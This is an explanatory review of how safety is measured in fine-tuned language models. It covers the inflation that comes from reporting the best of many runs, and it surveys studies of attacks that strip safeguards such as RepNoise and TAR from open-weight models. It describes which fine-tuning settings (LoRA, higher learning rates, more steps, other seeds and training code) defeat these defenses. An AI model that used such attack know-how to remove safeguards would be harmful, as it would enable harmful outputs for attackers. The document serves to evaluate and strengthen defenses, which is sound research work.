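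In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) propose choosing settings by performance on the new task, as practitioners do, and then measuring safety. They object that researchers often choose settings arbitrarily. Their example is SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two widely cited methods for preserving safety during LoRA fine-tuning, whose experiments differed in the layers trained, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful questions and the judge.

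They fine-tuned four models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, with 1 to 8 billion weights. The five datasets were Alpaca, school mathematics problems, two collections of science questions, and yes/no questions about short passages. Alpaca has no answer key, so only the other four could be used to set a capability goal. For each model and dataset they tried four LoRA settings, combining two ranks (the rank controls how many weights LoRA adds) with two choices of which layers to adapt, for a total of 80 runs of five epochs each. They tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to classify unsafe content.

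On the four datasets with answer keys, harm generally rose during the first one or two epochs and then fell, while task accuracy mostly kept improving. Both 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they had started. The smaller Qwen model, which gave harmful responses to 27% of the prompts before fine-tuning, finished safer. Only the smallest Llama became more harmful on average. The last epoch usually had the best accuracy, so a practitioner would probably keep that version. A team that stopped after one epoch could instead report harm near its peak.

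This pattern isn't settled. Fraser and colleagues, an overlapping team, had found a year earlier that harm rose or stayed level over five epochs. They trained at a tenth of the learning rate, and they counted how often a model complied with a request, whereas Llama Guard judges whether the response is harmful. Some of the conflict over epochs may come from this difference in judging. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to models trained on Alpaca, the smallest Llama became less harmful between the first and fifth epochs but complied more often.

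Measured safety also depends on the choice of prompts. After training on mathematics, the larger Llama was safer than the original model on one of the four prompt collections and less safe on another. Researchers can use a capability goal to choose which model to test, but not to decide which collection's result to trust.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also didn't vary the learning rate, the setting at the center of the dispute. They fixed it at 2 × 10⁻⁴, a value from the documentation of a fine-tuning library, and used capability to choose only among ranks, layers and epochs. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that choosing the learning rate by task accuracy would often favor a more harmful value. That wouldn't be a fault in the selection rule, since it would reveal a risk that real developers run.

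Several settings can meet the same goal. SafeLoRA adjusts a model's LoRA weights after training to restore some of its original safety. For the larger Llama on yes/no questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version scored 90.69% and gave harmful responses to 10.02% of the prompts. The safest version scored 90.44% and gave harmful responses to 7.11%. The difference in accuracy is four questions out of 1,600, far too small to justify a preference, but choosing strictly by accuracy would select the more harmful model. Researchers who choose by capability should therefore set a margin in advance and report the harmful response rate at every setting within it.

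A model can also meet the goal but give replies that can't be scored properly for safety. The smaller Qwen model reached 86.89% accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, with a harmful response rate of 48.74%. But models trained on this dataset had learned to answer with a single letter, and they often did so even when asked something dangerous. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A Llama model trained on yes/no questions replied only "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and the judge counted that as unsafe too. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under another language model, so that readers can spot incoherent output.

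A capability goal is most useful for typical-case claims, because it approximates what ordinary developers would do, and for comparisons, because it applies the same rule to both methods. An existence claim doesn't need one. For a worst-case claim it can be misleading, since an attacker doesn't have to care about accuracy on science questions. Kwak and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on ten examples designed to make it obey any instruction. The harmful response rate was 45.77% at the default setting and 0.0% at the tuned one, and the utility score was 3.03 at both. An ordinary developer would want the tuned setting, but an attacker would use the default or look for a more harmful setting.

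## How much picking the best run inflates a result

The lowest harmful response rate in a sweep may come from a lucky run or from a setting that really does weaken the safeguard less. Repeating the run will probably give a higher rate if it was lucky, and about the same rate if the setting is responsible. Even in the second case, readers who take that rate as typical will be wrong about the other settings. Most sweeps involve both luck and real differences between settings, so a repeat run can help reveal the luck, but only results from other settings can show how unusual the chosen one is.

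### Picking among equally good settings

Suppose a team makes *k* runs at settings that are all equally good, so that only luck separates them. Each score is the same true rate μ plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the score of run *i* is

*X*ᵢ = μ + σ × *Z*ᵢ

where *Z*ᵢ is a draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The run with the largest *Z* has the highest score, so over many repeats of the whole sweep the highest score averages

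μ + σ × *e*ₖ

where *e*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* standard normal draws. To calculate it, write Φ(*x*) for the chance that one draw falls below *x*. All *k* draws fall below *x* with probability Φ(*x*)ᵏ. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, and averaging *x* over that density gives

*e*ₖ = *k* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)ᵏ⁻¹ φ(*x*) d*x*

where φ is the bell curve. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives short code for the integral. It comes to 0 for one run, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.63 for twelve. (A University of Washington table has the same values for five and twelve, but misprints the entry for three as 0.346 instead of 0.846.)

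Researchers testing a defense want the lowest harmful response rate. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the expected lowest score is μ − σ × *e*ₖ, and the selection inflation is σ × *e*ₖ whether they pick the lowest score or the highest.

Runs in one sweep usually share their test prompts and their judge, so their errors are related. If the prompts happen to be easy to refuse, every score falls together, which doesn't help any particular run to win. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two runs. Each error then splits into two parts:

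σ√ρ × *C* + σ√(1−ρ) × *Z*ᵢ

*C* is the same for every run, so it doesn't affect which run is picked. It also averages zero, so it adds no inflation on average. Only the part that varies between runs contributes, which reduces the inflation to σ√(1−ρ) × *e*ₖ.

In a hypothetical example, a team tries twelve settings, each with a true harmful response rate of 20% and a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and reports the lowest rate. The table gives the expected lowest rate for that team and for teams that try fewer settings.

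| Settings tried | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| 12 | 15.1% | 16.5% |

The team that tried twelve settings would report about 15.1% if the errors are independent, even though no setting is truly better than 20%. Five tries produce about 70% as much inflation as twelve.

### Why the winner's error bar doesn't help

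Suppose the winning run scores 15.1% and the team reports the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard deviations either way, from 9.2% to 21.0%. Such an interval contains the true rate 95% of the time for a run chosen in advance, but only 74% of the time (0.975¹²) for the best of twelve independent runs. It misses whenever any of the twelve is off by more than 1.96 standard deviations in the favorable direction. Almost all the misses make the model look too safe.

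An error bar that reflects only the number of test prompts is narrower. With 330 prompts, it would run from 11.2% to 19.0% and exclude the true rate.

Each candidate's score is an unbiased estimate on its own, but the winning candidate's score is biased because the same data was used to select it. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as probably one of the hardest ideas in validation.

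### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes normal errors, which can't hold for harmful response rates close to zero, since a rate can't fall below zero. It also assumes that the team fixed its list of settings beforehand, so it doesn't apply if the researchers choose each learning rate after seeing the last result, or stop when they like the result. Readers also need to know *k* to use the formula.

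Luck inflates the best result most when all settings have the same true rate. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove that real differences between candidates can only reduce this part of the inflation. For example, a setting that is far better than the rest is picked whether or not its run was lucky.

Equal noise matters too. If some settings are noisier than others, a noisy one is more likely to produce the extreme score that wins.

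Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a fuller version of this model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the language model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. When a rewrite was accepted in the first round, its measured gain exceeded its real gain by an average of 9.1 points with 16 test questions, compared with a predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the difference was 3.2 points, compared with a predicted 3.8. Predictions for individual tasks were sometimes several points off, and the study measured accuracy rather than safety.

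People often approximate *e*ₖ as √(2 ln *k*), which can be badly wrong. For four runs, it gives 1.67 when the correct value is 1.03. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, used this shortcut on their own model-selection program, which had been choosing models by their test scores. Treating the errors as independent, they predicted an inflation of 1.30 accuracy points, but they measured only 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 with eighty. Part of the gap arose because they measured against a model chosen on separate data rather than against the average candidate. The main reason was that all the candidates faced the same test examples, so most of the noise canceled out. Shared prompts would have a similar effect in a safety sweep, but they wouldn't cancel luck in training.

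### How noisy safety scores are

The standard deviation σ varies widely between safety papers. *DACE* (2026) compares two safety-training methods, DACE and MAGIC, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three training seeds for each method. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the attack success rate had a standard deviation of 0.70 points for DACE and 1.55 for MAGIC, and the two averages were 12.83 points apart. Even the best of twelve MAGIC runs would be only about 2.5 points better than average, so seed luck can't account for that gap.

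*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a much noisier case. It tests two defenses, RepNoise and BECON, meant to keep an open model safe when an attacker fine-tunes it. In the main tables, which used one seed, RepNoise had a lower harmful score than BECON under two of the attacks. The researchers then repeated those two attacks with more seeds.

| Attack | Defense | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
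|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

RepNoise won only with the first seed. On average, BECON did better under the 20-epoch attack, and the two were nearly equal under the other attack. There's no sign that anyone chose the first seed for its result. But the researchers repeated only comparisons that RepNoise had won, so its later scores were likely to be worse even if the defenses were equally good. A fairer check would also have repeated some comparisons that it had lost.

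Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point spread across five seeds. Five normal draws span 2.33 standard deviations on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. This was the widest spread in their study, so it probably overstates the usual noise. The 3 points in the hypothetical example are therefore plausible for a small fine-tuned model, but they are not a general figure.

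Some of this noise comes from evaluation rather than training. When Fraser and colleagues tested each model five times with some randomness in its responses, the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that decisions to refuse or comply flipped at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1.0, where word choice is fairly random, and 7.8% at temperature 0.

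Picking the best run inflates a result more when the test set is very small. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes two runs of the same configuration whose refusal rates differed by 20 percentage points, which was a difference of two responses on a ten-prompt test.

A few seeds also give only a rough estimate of σ. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which measured accuracy rather than safety, three seeds at one configuration scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Across that range, picking the best of twelve independent runs would inflate the result by about 4 to 45 points. Correcting a published score with a σ from three runs is therefore close to guesswork, and it's better to run the chosen setting again.

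### Running the chosen setting again

A fresh run uses the chosen setting with a new training seed and new test prompts. Its errors did not affect the choice, so they are as likely to be unfavorable as favorable. In the hypothetical example, its expected score is 20%, however many settings the team tried. The team should report the fresh run's score as the main result. Averaging it with the winning score would bring back half the inflation. Repeating the fresh run until the team gets a number it likes would also inflate the result, because the team would again be selecting a favorable run.

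A rerun needs both a new seed and new prompts, since either could have inflated the original result by chance. The new prompts should come from the same collection as the old ones, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that switching collections can change the conclusion about a model.

Researchers can sometimes get fresh data by splitting the data they have. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the prompts that most often broke one model would also break another. They used half of the first model's responses to pick the most effective tenth of the prompts, then used the other half to measure how well those prompts worked. A prompt picked because of luck in the first half got no benefit from that luck in the second. Splitting the responses this way corrects for noise in them, but not for a lucky training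 run, because both halves come from the same run.

A fresh run removes the bias but still leaves noise. When Hu and Tang scored instructions on 64 questions not used for selection, the average bias disappeared, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. In the hypothetical example, the standard deviation is 3 points for one fresh run and about 1.3 points for the average of five independent runs.

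The fresh score also describes the setting the team chose, which may not be the best one available. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that, in most cases of interest, there is no general unbiased estimator of the best candidate's true average. A team can therefore get an unbiased score more easily for the setting it chose than for the best one available.

### When the settings really differ

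Suppose the true rates also differ between settings, with a standard deviation of *s*. If these differences are also roughly normal, and the errors are independent, the scores have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + σ²). The best score is expected to be *e*ₖ of these standard deviations from the average. Luck accounts for a share σ²/(*s*² + σ²) of that distance, and real differences account for the rest. Hu and Tang use the same relationship, which comes from animal breeding.

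Another hypothetical sweep has twelve settings, an average rate of 20%, σ of 3 points and *s* of 4. The total spread is 5 points, so the expected lowest score is about 11.9%. A fresh run at that setting would give about 14.8%, so about three points of the apparent eight-point improvement came from luck and the other five from the setting itself. A developer who copies the setting exactly will benefit from those five points, but one who uses an ordinary setting from the same range should expect a rate closer to 20%. Fresh runs at the chosen setting would not reveal this difference, however many were done.

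Real differences between settings probably explain most of the spread in the Llama-2 grid of Qi and colleagues, where the harmful response rate ran from 15.8% to 46.4%. The eight results have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Nobody measured the run-to-run noise, but if it were 3 points, it would account for only about 7% of the variance, and rerunning the setting with the lowest rate would probably raise that rate by only about a point.

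### The expected best result by search budget

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes describing a whole sweep by plotting the expected best result against the search budget, meaning the number of settings tried. The plot shows what result someone could expect from trying only some of the settings. It needs no additional training because it reuses the runs the team has already made.

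Suppose a team has drawn *B* settings at random from its search space. Sort the scores from worst to best as *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*_B. The share of runs that score no better than *v*ᵢ is *i*/*B*, so the chance that *n* new draws all score no better than *v*ᵢ is about (*i*/*B*)ⁿ. Subtracting the same quantity for the next worse score gives the chance that *v*ᵢ is the best of the *n*. The estimate is therefore

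expected best of *n* = Σ *v*ᵢ × [(*i*/*B*)ⁿ − ((*i*−1)/*B*)ⁿ]

The Llama-2 results make a small example if we treat the eight cells as random draws, although they came from a fixed grid. For a budget of two runs, the best cell (15.8%) gets a weight of 1 − (7/8)², or 15/64, and the worst (46.4%) gets 1/64. The eight weighted scores add up to 22.5%.

| Settings tried | Expected lowest rate, original formula | Expected lowest rate, unbiased formula |
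|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| 8 | 16.5% | 15.8% |

The last column uses a correction from Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. They proved that the original formula gives estimates that are too low on average, because it can count the same run more than once among the *n* draws, and a sample with repeats has fewer chances to include a good result. Their version averages the best score over every set of *n* different runs, which gives *v*ᵢ a weight of C(*i*−1, *n*−1)/C(*B*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

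The ranking of two methods can depend on the budget. A hypothetical fine-tuning method with a harmful response rate of 18% at every setting would look much safer than the Llama-2 recipe to someone who tries one setting at random, but slightly less safe to someone who tries all eight. At a budget of four, the two formulas rank the two methods differently.

Dodge and colleagues found that the ranking of text classification models can reverse depending on how many hyperparameter settings are tried. Logistic regression had a higher expected accuracy than a convolutional neural network with fewer than ten tries, but the network was ahead with more. Reporting only the best of fifty runs for each model would not have shown this reversal.

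The unbiased formula isn't necessarily the better choice. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations, with 25 runs per model, the original formula on average ranked two classifiers in the wrong order at budgets of 20 to 25. But Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased formula's estimates vary more from sample to sample. In their test, the unbiased formula picked the wrong model more often, and they still recommended the original.

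The disagreement matters less if researchers show how uncertain the curve is. Tang and colleagues found that 95% intervals from the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the existing runs, contained the true value only about 70% of the time by a budget of 20. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) developed bands that have the stated coverage for the whole curve at once, without assuming that scores are normally distributed. They put bounds on *F*(*y*), the chance that a single run scores *y* or lower. The chance that the best of *k* runs scores *y* or lower is *F*(*y*)ᵏ, so raising the bounds to the power *k* gives bounds for the best of *k*.

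They also showed that a curve without bands can mislead. In one sample of 25 runs per model, a more complex text classifier eventually overtook a simpler one, but in another sample of 25 it never did. The bands showed that neither sample was large enough to tell whether it would.

Useful confidence bands require many runs. In the main case study of Lourie and colleagues, 80% bands needed fifty runs to cover a budget of eight, or about 6.25 runs per unit of budget. At that ratio, the eight Llama-2 results would cover a budget of one.

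The bands also require independent random draws, which tuning by hand doesn't provide. They are exact only for continuous scores. A rate based on 330 prompts moves in steps, so a safety paper would need the more conservative version that Lourie and colleagues describe. The curve also depends on the search space, so a different space can reverse a comparison.

The curve assumes that whoever tunes the model picks the setting with the lowest harmful response rate. A developer who tunes for task accuracy would need a different curve, showing the harmful response rate of the most accurate model at each tuning budget. That rate could rise as the developer tries more settings.

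## Narrow attack settings in claims that a safeguard survives fine-tuning

Researchers can make a safeguard look like it survives fine-tuning by testing it against a weak attack. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep training it, and a short run on harmful data is often enough to remove its refusals. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses to make this harder. They usually run the test attacks themselves, so they choose the learning rates and step counts that their own safeguard has to withstand. Once the model is public, a real attacker can keep trying different settings until one works.

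A claim that a safeguard survives fine-tuning is a claim about the worst case, so success at one attack setting can't establish it. Most papers test more than one setting, but they differ in how many they test, how strong the attacks are and how they combine the results.

### How RepNoise and TAR aim to work

RepNoise, short for representation noising, is a 2024 defense against harmful fine-tuning. Its developers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat so that the numbers it computes internally, layer by layer, would resemble random noise when it processed harmful questions and answers. They aimed to remove the harmful information so that later fine-tuning would have little to build on. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that in the original tests, the protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning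 on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The main tests used learning rates of 3, 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵.

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) rehearses the attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied it mainly to hazardous knowledge. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget material in one field, such as biosecurity, and then repeated three steps 750 times:

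1. Fine-tune the current model for 64 steps on selected data, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how uncertain the attacked model is about hazardous text.
3. Adjust the weights from before the attack so that a similar attack would leave the model more uncertain, while preserving its other abilities.

Writing *w* for the released weights, TAR looks for the *w* that minimizes

λ₁ × E[*L*₁(attack(*w*))] + λ₂ × *L*₂(*w*)

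*L*₁ is low when the model is very uncertain about hazardous text, *L*₂ is low when it still handles ordinary text well, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. E is the average over the rehearsed attacks. *L*₁ depends on attack(*w*), the weights after an attack, and not on *w* itself. TAR therefore trains the model against a particular set of attacks, and the protection may not carry over to others.

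The TAR researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. On the biosecurity questions, the original model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 24.0%. The researchers then attacked the TAR model in up to 28 ways, with runs of up to 5,000 steps, and reported an average score of 31.3% afterward. The best competing defense averaged 57.2%. TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.9%.

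### Running the same attacks five times

Qi and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on the 2023 Llama-2 grid, downloaded the protected models that both teams had released and repeated some of the original attacks. For RepNoise they kept the same code, data, hyperparameters and harmfulness classifier, and changed only the order of the training examples. The original code used a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different seeds.

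The researchers reproduced the original scores when they turned shuffling off again, and those scores fell within the range of the new ones. But at learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the protected model in the worst of the five runs ended up almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama-2 after the same attack.

TAR gave a similar result. The original paper reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Those figures were also within the new range, but with five seeds, the most successful run of each attack scored above 60%, not far below the original model.

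There is no sign that either team picked a favorable seed. The RepNoise code had no randomness to pick from, and a single run would be expected to land somewhere in the range of possible results. But one run isn't enough to tell how wide that range is.

Reporting the most extreme of several runs normally exaggerates a result, as the best-of-*k* formula shows. Here, most of the increase reflects harm an attacker can achieve, because an attacker who trains five models can keep the most harmful one. Any part due to luck with the test questions would disappear on a second test, but such luck is very unlikely to explain a rise from 25% to over 60%. A paper that reports the worst run should also report the number of runs.

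The results also depended on details that papers rarely count as settings. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with the same listed hyperparameters, but replaced the teams' own training programs with a widely used one from Hugging Face. RepNoise then gave no more protection than the unprotected model had, and the attacks on TAR succeeded more consistently. One TAR attack that had sometimes failed also worked reliably when only its learning-rate schedule, which sets how the rate rises and falls during training, was changed.

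The researchers traced this to the first few steps of training. In two of the original attacks, the model's error shot up at the start, and they suspect that the resulting large updates damaged the model before it could relearn anything. TAR's protection may therefore have depended partly on unstable training, which only some settings produce. Tamirisa and colleagues had replaced an earlier version of their loss during development because of a similar problem. That version made the attacker's error explode for a few steps but left it low afterward.

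Qi and colleagues also question whether either method removes information at all. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its biosecurity score after training on data chosen to exclude the material TAR was meant to remove. An early release of the TAR model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later release fixed this, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

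### Averages and worst cases

The TAR paper's main table gave the average score across all the attacks. According to Qi and colleagues, 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks were variants of one attack on one dataset, with different learning rates, optimizers, schedules, batch sizes and fine-tuning methods. The other eight used three other datasets. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, the method that broke the safeguard.

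Averaging scores across attacks can hide the ones that succeed. In a hypothetical test of 28 attacks, suppose 26 leave the score at 25%, no better than guessing, while two LoRA attacks restore it to 70%. The average is 28.2%, which makes the safeguard look almost fully intact. With ten LoRA attacks and 18 others, the average for the same model would be 41.1%, though the worst case would still be 70%.

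The average result across attacks depends on how many versions of each attack the researchers run, so the list of attacks is a researcher degree of freedom. An average can suit a claim about the typical case, but attackers don't choose at random from a researcher's list, and if one method fails, they can switch to one that works.

Tamirisa and colleagues settled on many of the attacks early in the project and added others that they found broke intermediate versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to build a defense, and it made the test harder, which gave them another reason to expect a low average. But they also developed the final version knowing many of the test attacks, so its average on those attacks probably overstates how well it would do against unfamiliar ones.

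Both teams disclosed failures of their defenses. The RepNoise developers said that high learning rates could break theirs, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues published the results of each attack, including the LoRA attacks that succeeded. Qi and colleagues chose these two papers partly because both clearly defined their attackers and stated when their defenses failed. The papers' weakness lay in what they emphasized and how much they tested. Someone who read only TAR's abstract would learn that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but not that LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, removed it.

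A later version of the TAR paper describes 26 biosecurity attacks, run for 500 steps by default, and gives a slightly higher average of 35.2%. It says robustness varied against LoRA-style methods and against some learning rates unlike those used in TAR's training.

### Longer attacks

*A Few Steps Further* tested the effect of step count. The researchers applied six defenses to each of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They attacked each defended model at three peak learning rates, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, using 9,000 harmful examples and 3,375 steps, and attacked unprotected models the same way. They tested every model at 21 checkpoints, spaced more closely early in the run. All 72 attacks on defended models left them more harmful than at release.

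The harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, a judge that rates each response from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be for the harmful request. Scores rose by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, while the unprotected one ended at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first of three passes through the data, at about the same point as in the unprotected model, so a test that stopped before then would have found the safeguard intact.

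However, even a slight rise in harmfulness counts as "more harmful than at release", and the smallest rise was only 0.022. The clearest exception was a defense called VAA on the Zephyr model, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But VAA also lowered Zephyr's accuracy on general-knowledge and reasoning questions before the attack, from 66.4% for the ordinary version to 42.5%.

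Some of the attacks damaged the model as well as its safeguard. At the highest learning rate, Qwen3 defended with VAA reached a harmfulness of 0.363 partway through the attack and finished at 0.241, while its capability score fell from 45.5% to 25.5%. That is close to the score expected from guessing on a test with four options per question, so the attacker would have gained a harmful model of little use. A defense called Vaccine did much worse on Llama-2 at the same learning rate. Harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and capability improved from 45.1% to 53.7%.

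The study itself is limited to one seed per run and one harmful dataset, and it tested neither RepNoise nor TAR. Its runs stopped after three passes through the data, so VAA on Zephyr might fail in a longer run. The checkpoints also don't quite show what shorter attacks would do, because each comes from a schedule planned for 3,375 steps, in which the learning rate rises for the first 337. After 100 steps the rate is still less than a third of its peak, and an attacker who planned to stop there would probably have raised it sooner. The curves may therefore make the defenses look better against short attacks than they are.

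### Other learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten earlier defenses at several learning rates. Domenic Rosati was also the first author of the RepNoise paper, so this is partly a retest of his own work. They fine-tuned each model to recover biosecurity knowledge and counted the steps until it scored above 60% on WMDP. The table gives averages over three seeds for some of the models. "Not reached" means that the average was still below 60% when the runs ended after 510 steps, and the final score is in brackets.

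| Model | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| RepNoise | Not reached (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| No defense | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

TAR withstood 510 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ but only about 126 at 5 × 10⁻⁶, so a paper that reported only the lower rate would be accurate but would leave out the faster failure. Similarly, a model whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of its original training data held for 510 steps at 10⁻⁵ but reached 60% after about 126 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵.

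TAR did slow the attacks down. ELM, a method for erasing knowledge, started from a lower score than TAR (20.4% versus 29.0%) but reached 60% in 23 steps at 10⁻⁵, while TAR took 66. A paper could fairly claim this roughly threefold delay, but 43 extra steps would hardly hinder an attacker.

These results aren't fully consistent with the original ones, in which TAR withstood some attacks of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is between the rates in the last two columns. The base model was different (Llama-3.1 instead of Llama-3), and the training data may have been too. The learning rate matters within each study, but there's no single rate above which TAR always fails.

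Rosati and colleagues also built their own defense, SpecDef, which is designed to make every practical learning rate fail. In the standard theory of gradient descent, the largest learning rate that keeps training stable is about 1/*L*, where *L* measures how sharply the error curves as the weights change. SpecDef multiplies a few of the largest singular values of certain weight matrices, which increases *L* enormously, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. Training then breaks down at ordinary learning rates, and any rate low enough to be stable is too low to teach the model anything.

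With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to recover the biosecurity knowledge collapsed within about ten to twenty steps, at all five learning rates. Ordinary benchmark scores changed by a point or less, even with much larger multipliers. Stopping the model from learning to answer harmful requests was harder. At most learning rates, a multiplier of 10,000 made training collapse for only some seeds, and it took a multiplier of one million to make every run collapse. A multiplier that is too small may help the attacker by speeding up training without breaking it.

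The SpecDef paper discloses two serious limits. The method blocks all fine-tuning, so honest developers can't adapt the model either. The researchers also prove that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by making the model larger. In a small test model, this took roughly four to ten times as many weights, depending on the multiplier. They conclude that SpecDef can help prevent accidental damage but can't provide security against a determined attacker.

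### Searching for the strongest attack

A research team can also search for the attack settings that do the most harm, instead of fixing a list in advance. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, did this for 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defenses. They used nine kinds of attack, including two that trained on harmless data. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 configurations. The researchers reported the configuration with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%.

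Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12 compared with the same model without a defense, but before any attack its MMLU-Pro score was already about 0.18, compared with 0.45. (Some of that loss came from giving answers in the wrong format.)

The 10% limit on lost capability matters because a search for harm alone can pick a broken model. When the researchers dropped the limit, the most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. It complied with harmful requests, but its answers would probably have been of little use. A limit on lost capability also suits a worst-case test better than a limit on learning rate, because it excludes attacks that make the model useless, whatever their settings, and keeps every attack that a real attacker would want.

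Hossain and colleagues also compared weak and strong versions of the same attack. They point out that several defenses were designed for weaker attackers than theirs, so testing them only at full strength could be unfair. In the weakened version of a LoRA attack, training lasted at most 64 steps and only 2% of the data was harmful. The comparison had three stages:

1. Search for the strongest weakened attack on the unprotected model.
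2. Tune the defense against that attack.
3. Search again for the strongest attack of each kind on the newly defended model.

Tuning helped under the weakened attack. With a defense called Booster, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, every combination of model and defense tested this way scored at least 0.82, including Booster on Qwen3-8B.

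A paper could therefore have reported accurate results that made the defense look excellent by including only the weakened attack, or useless by including only the full one. The third stage also matters because the best attack on an unprotected model may not be the best attack on a defended one. Without a second search, a defense could look strong just because its developers had tuned it against the one attack used to test it.

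Hossain and colleagues cite a review of the field which found that developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that even the best defenses last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them.

### When a limited claim is legitimate

Developers of a defense can rightly reply that no safeguard stops every attack and that a limited claim is still worth making. Qi and colleagues compare such claims to US safe ratings. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert burglar with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is honest even though a burglar with more time could get in, because the limits are part of the rating.

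For a fine-tuning defense, the equivalent is to state the limits before running the attacks and to repeat them wherever the claim appears. If researchers set the limits afterward, they can choose ones that cover only the attacks the safeguard survived, which is a forking path. If the limits appear only in an appendix, readers will take "resists fine-tuning" to mean all fine-tuning.

RepNoise and TAR fell short of this in different ways. The RepNoise developers tested a range of learning rates but, according to Qi and colleagues, didn't explicitly include that range in their description of the attacker. If they had, the failures at higher rates would have been outside the claim, but the failures with new seeds at 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵ would still have counted against it. The TAR paper did limit its attacker, who had full access to the weights and could fine-tune for roughly 1,000 to 5,000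 steps. That description doesn't exclude LoRA, so the successful LoRA attacks count against the paper's claim as stated.

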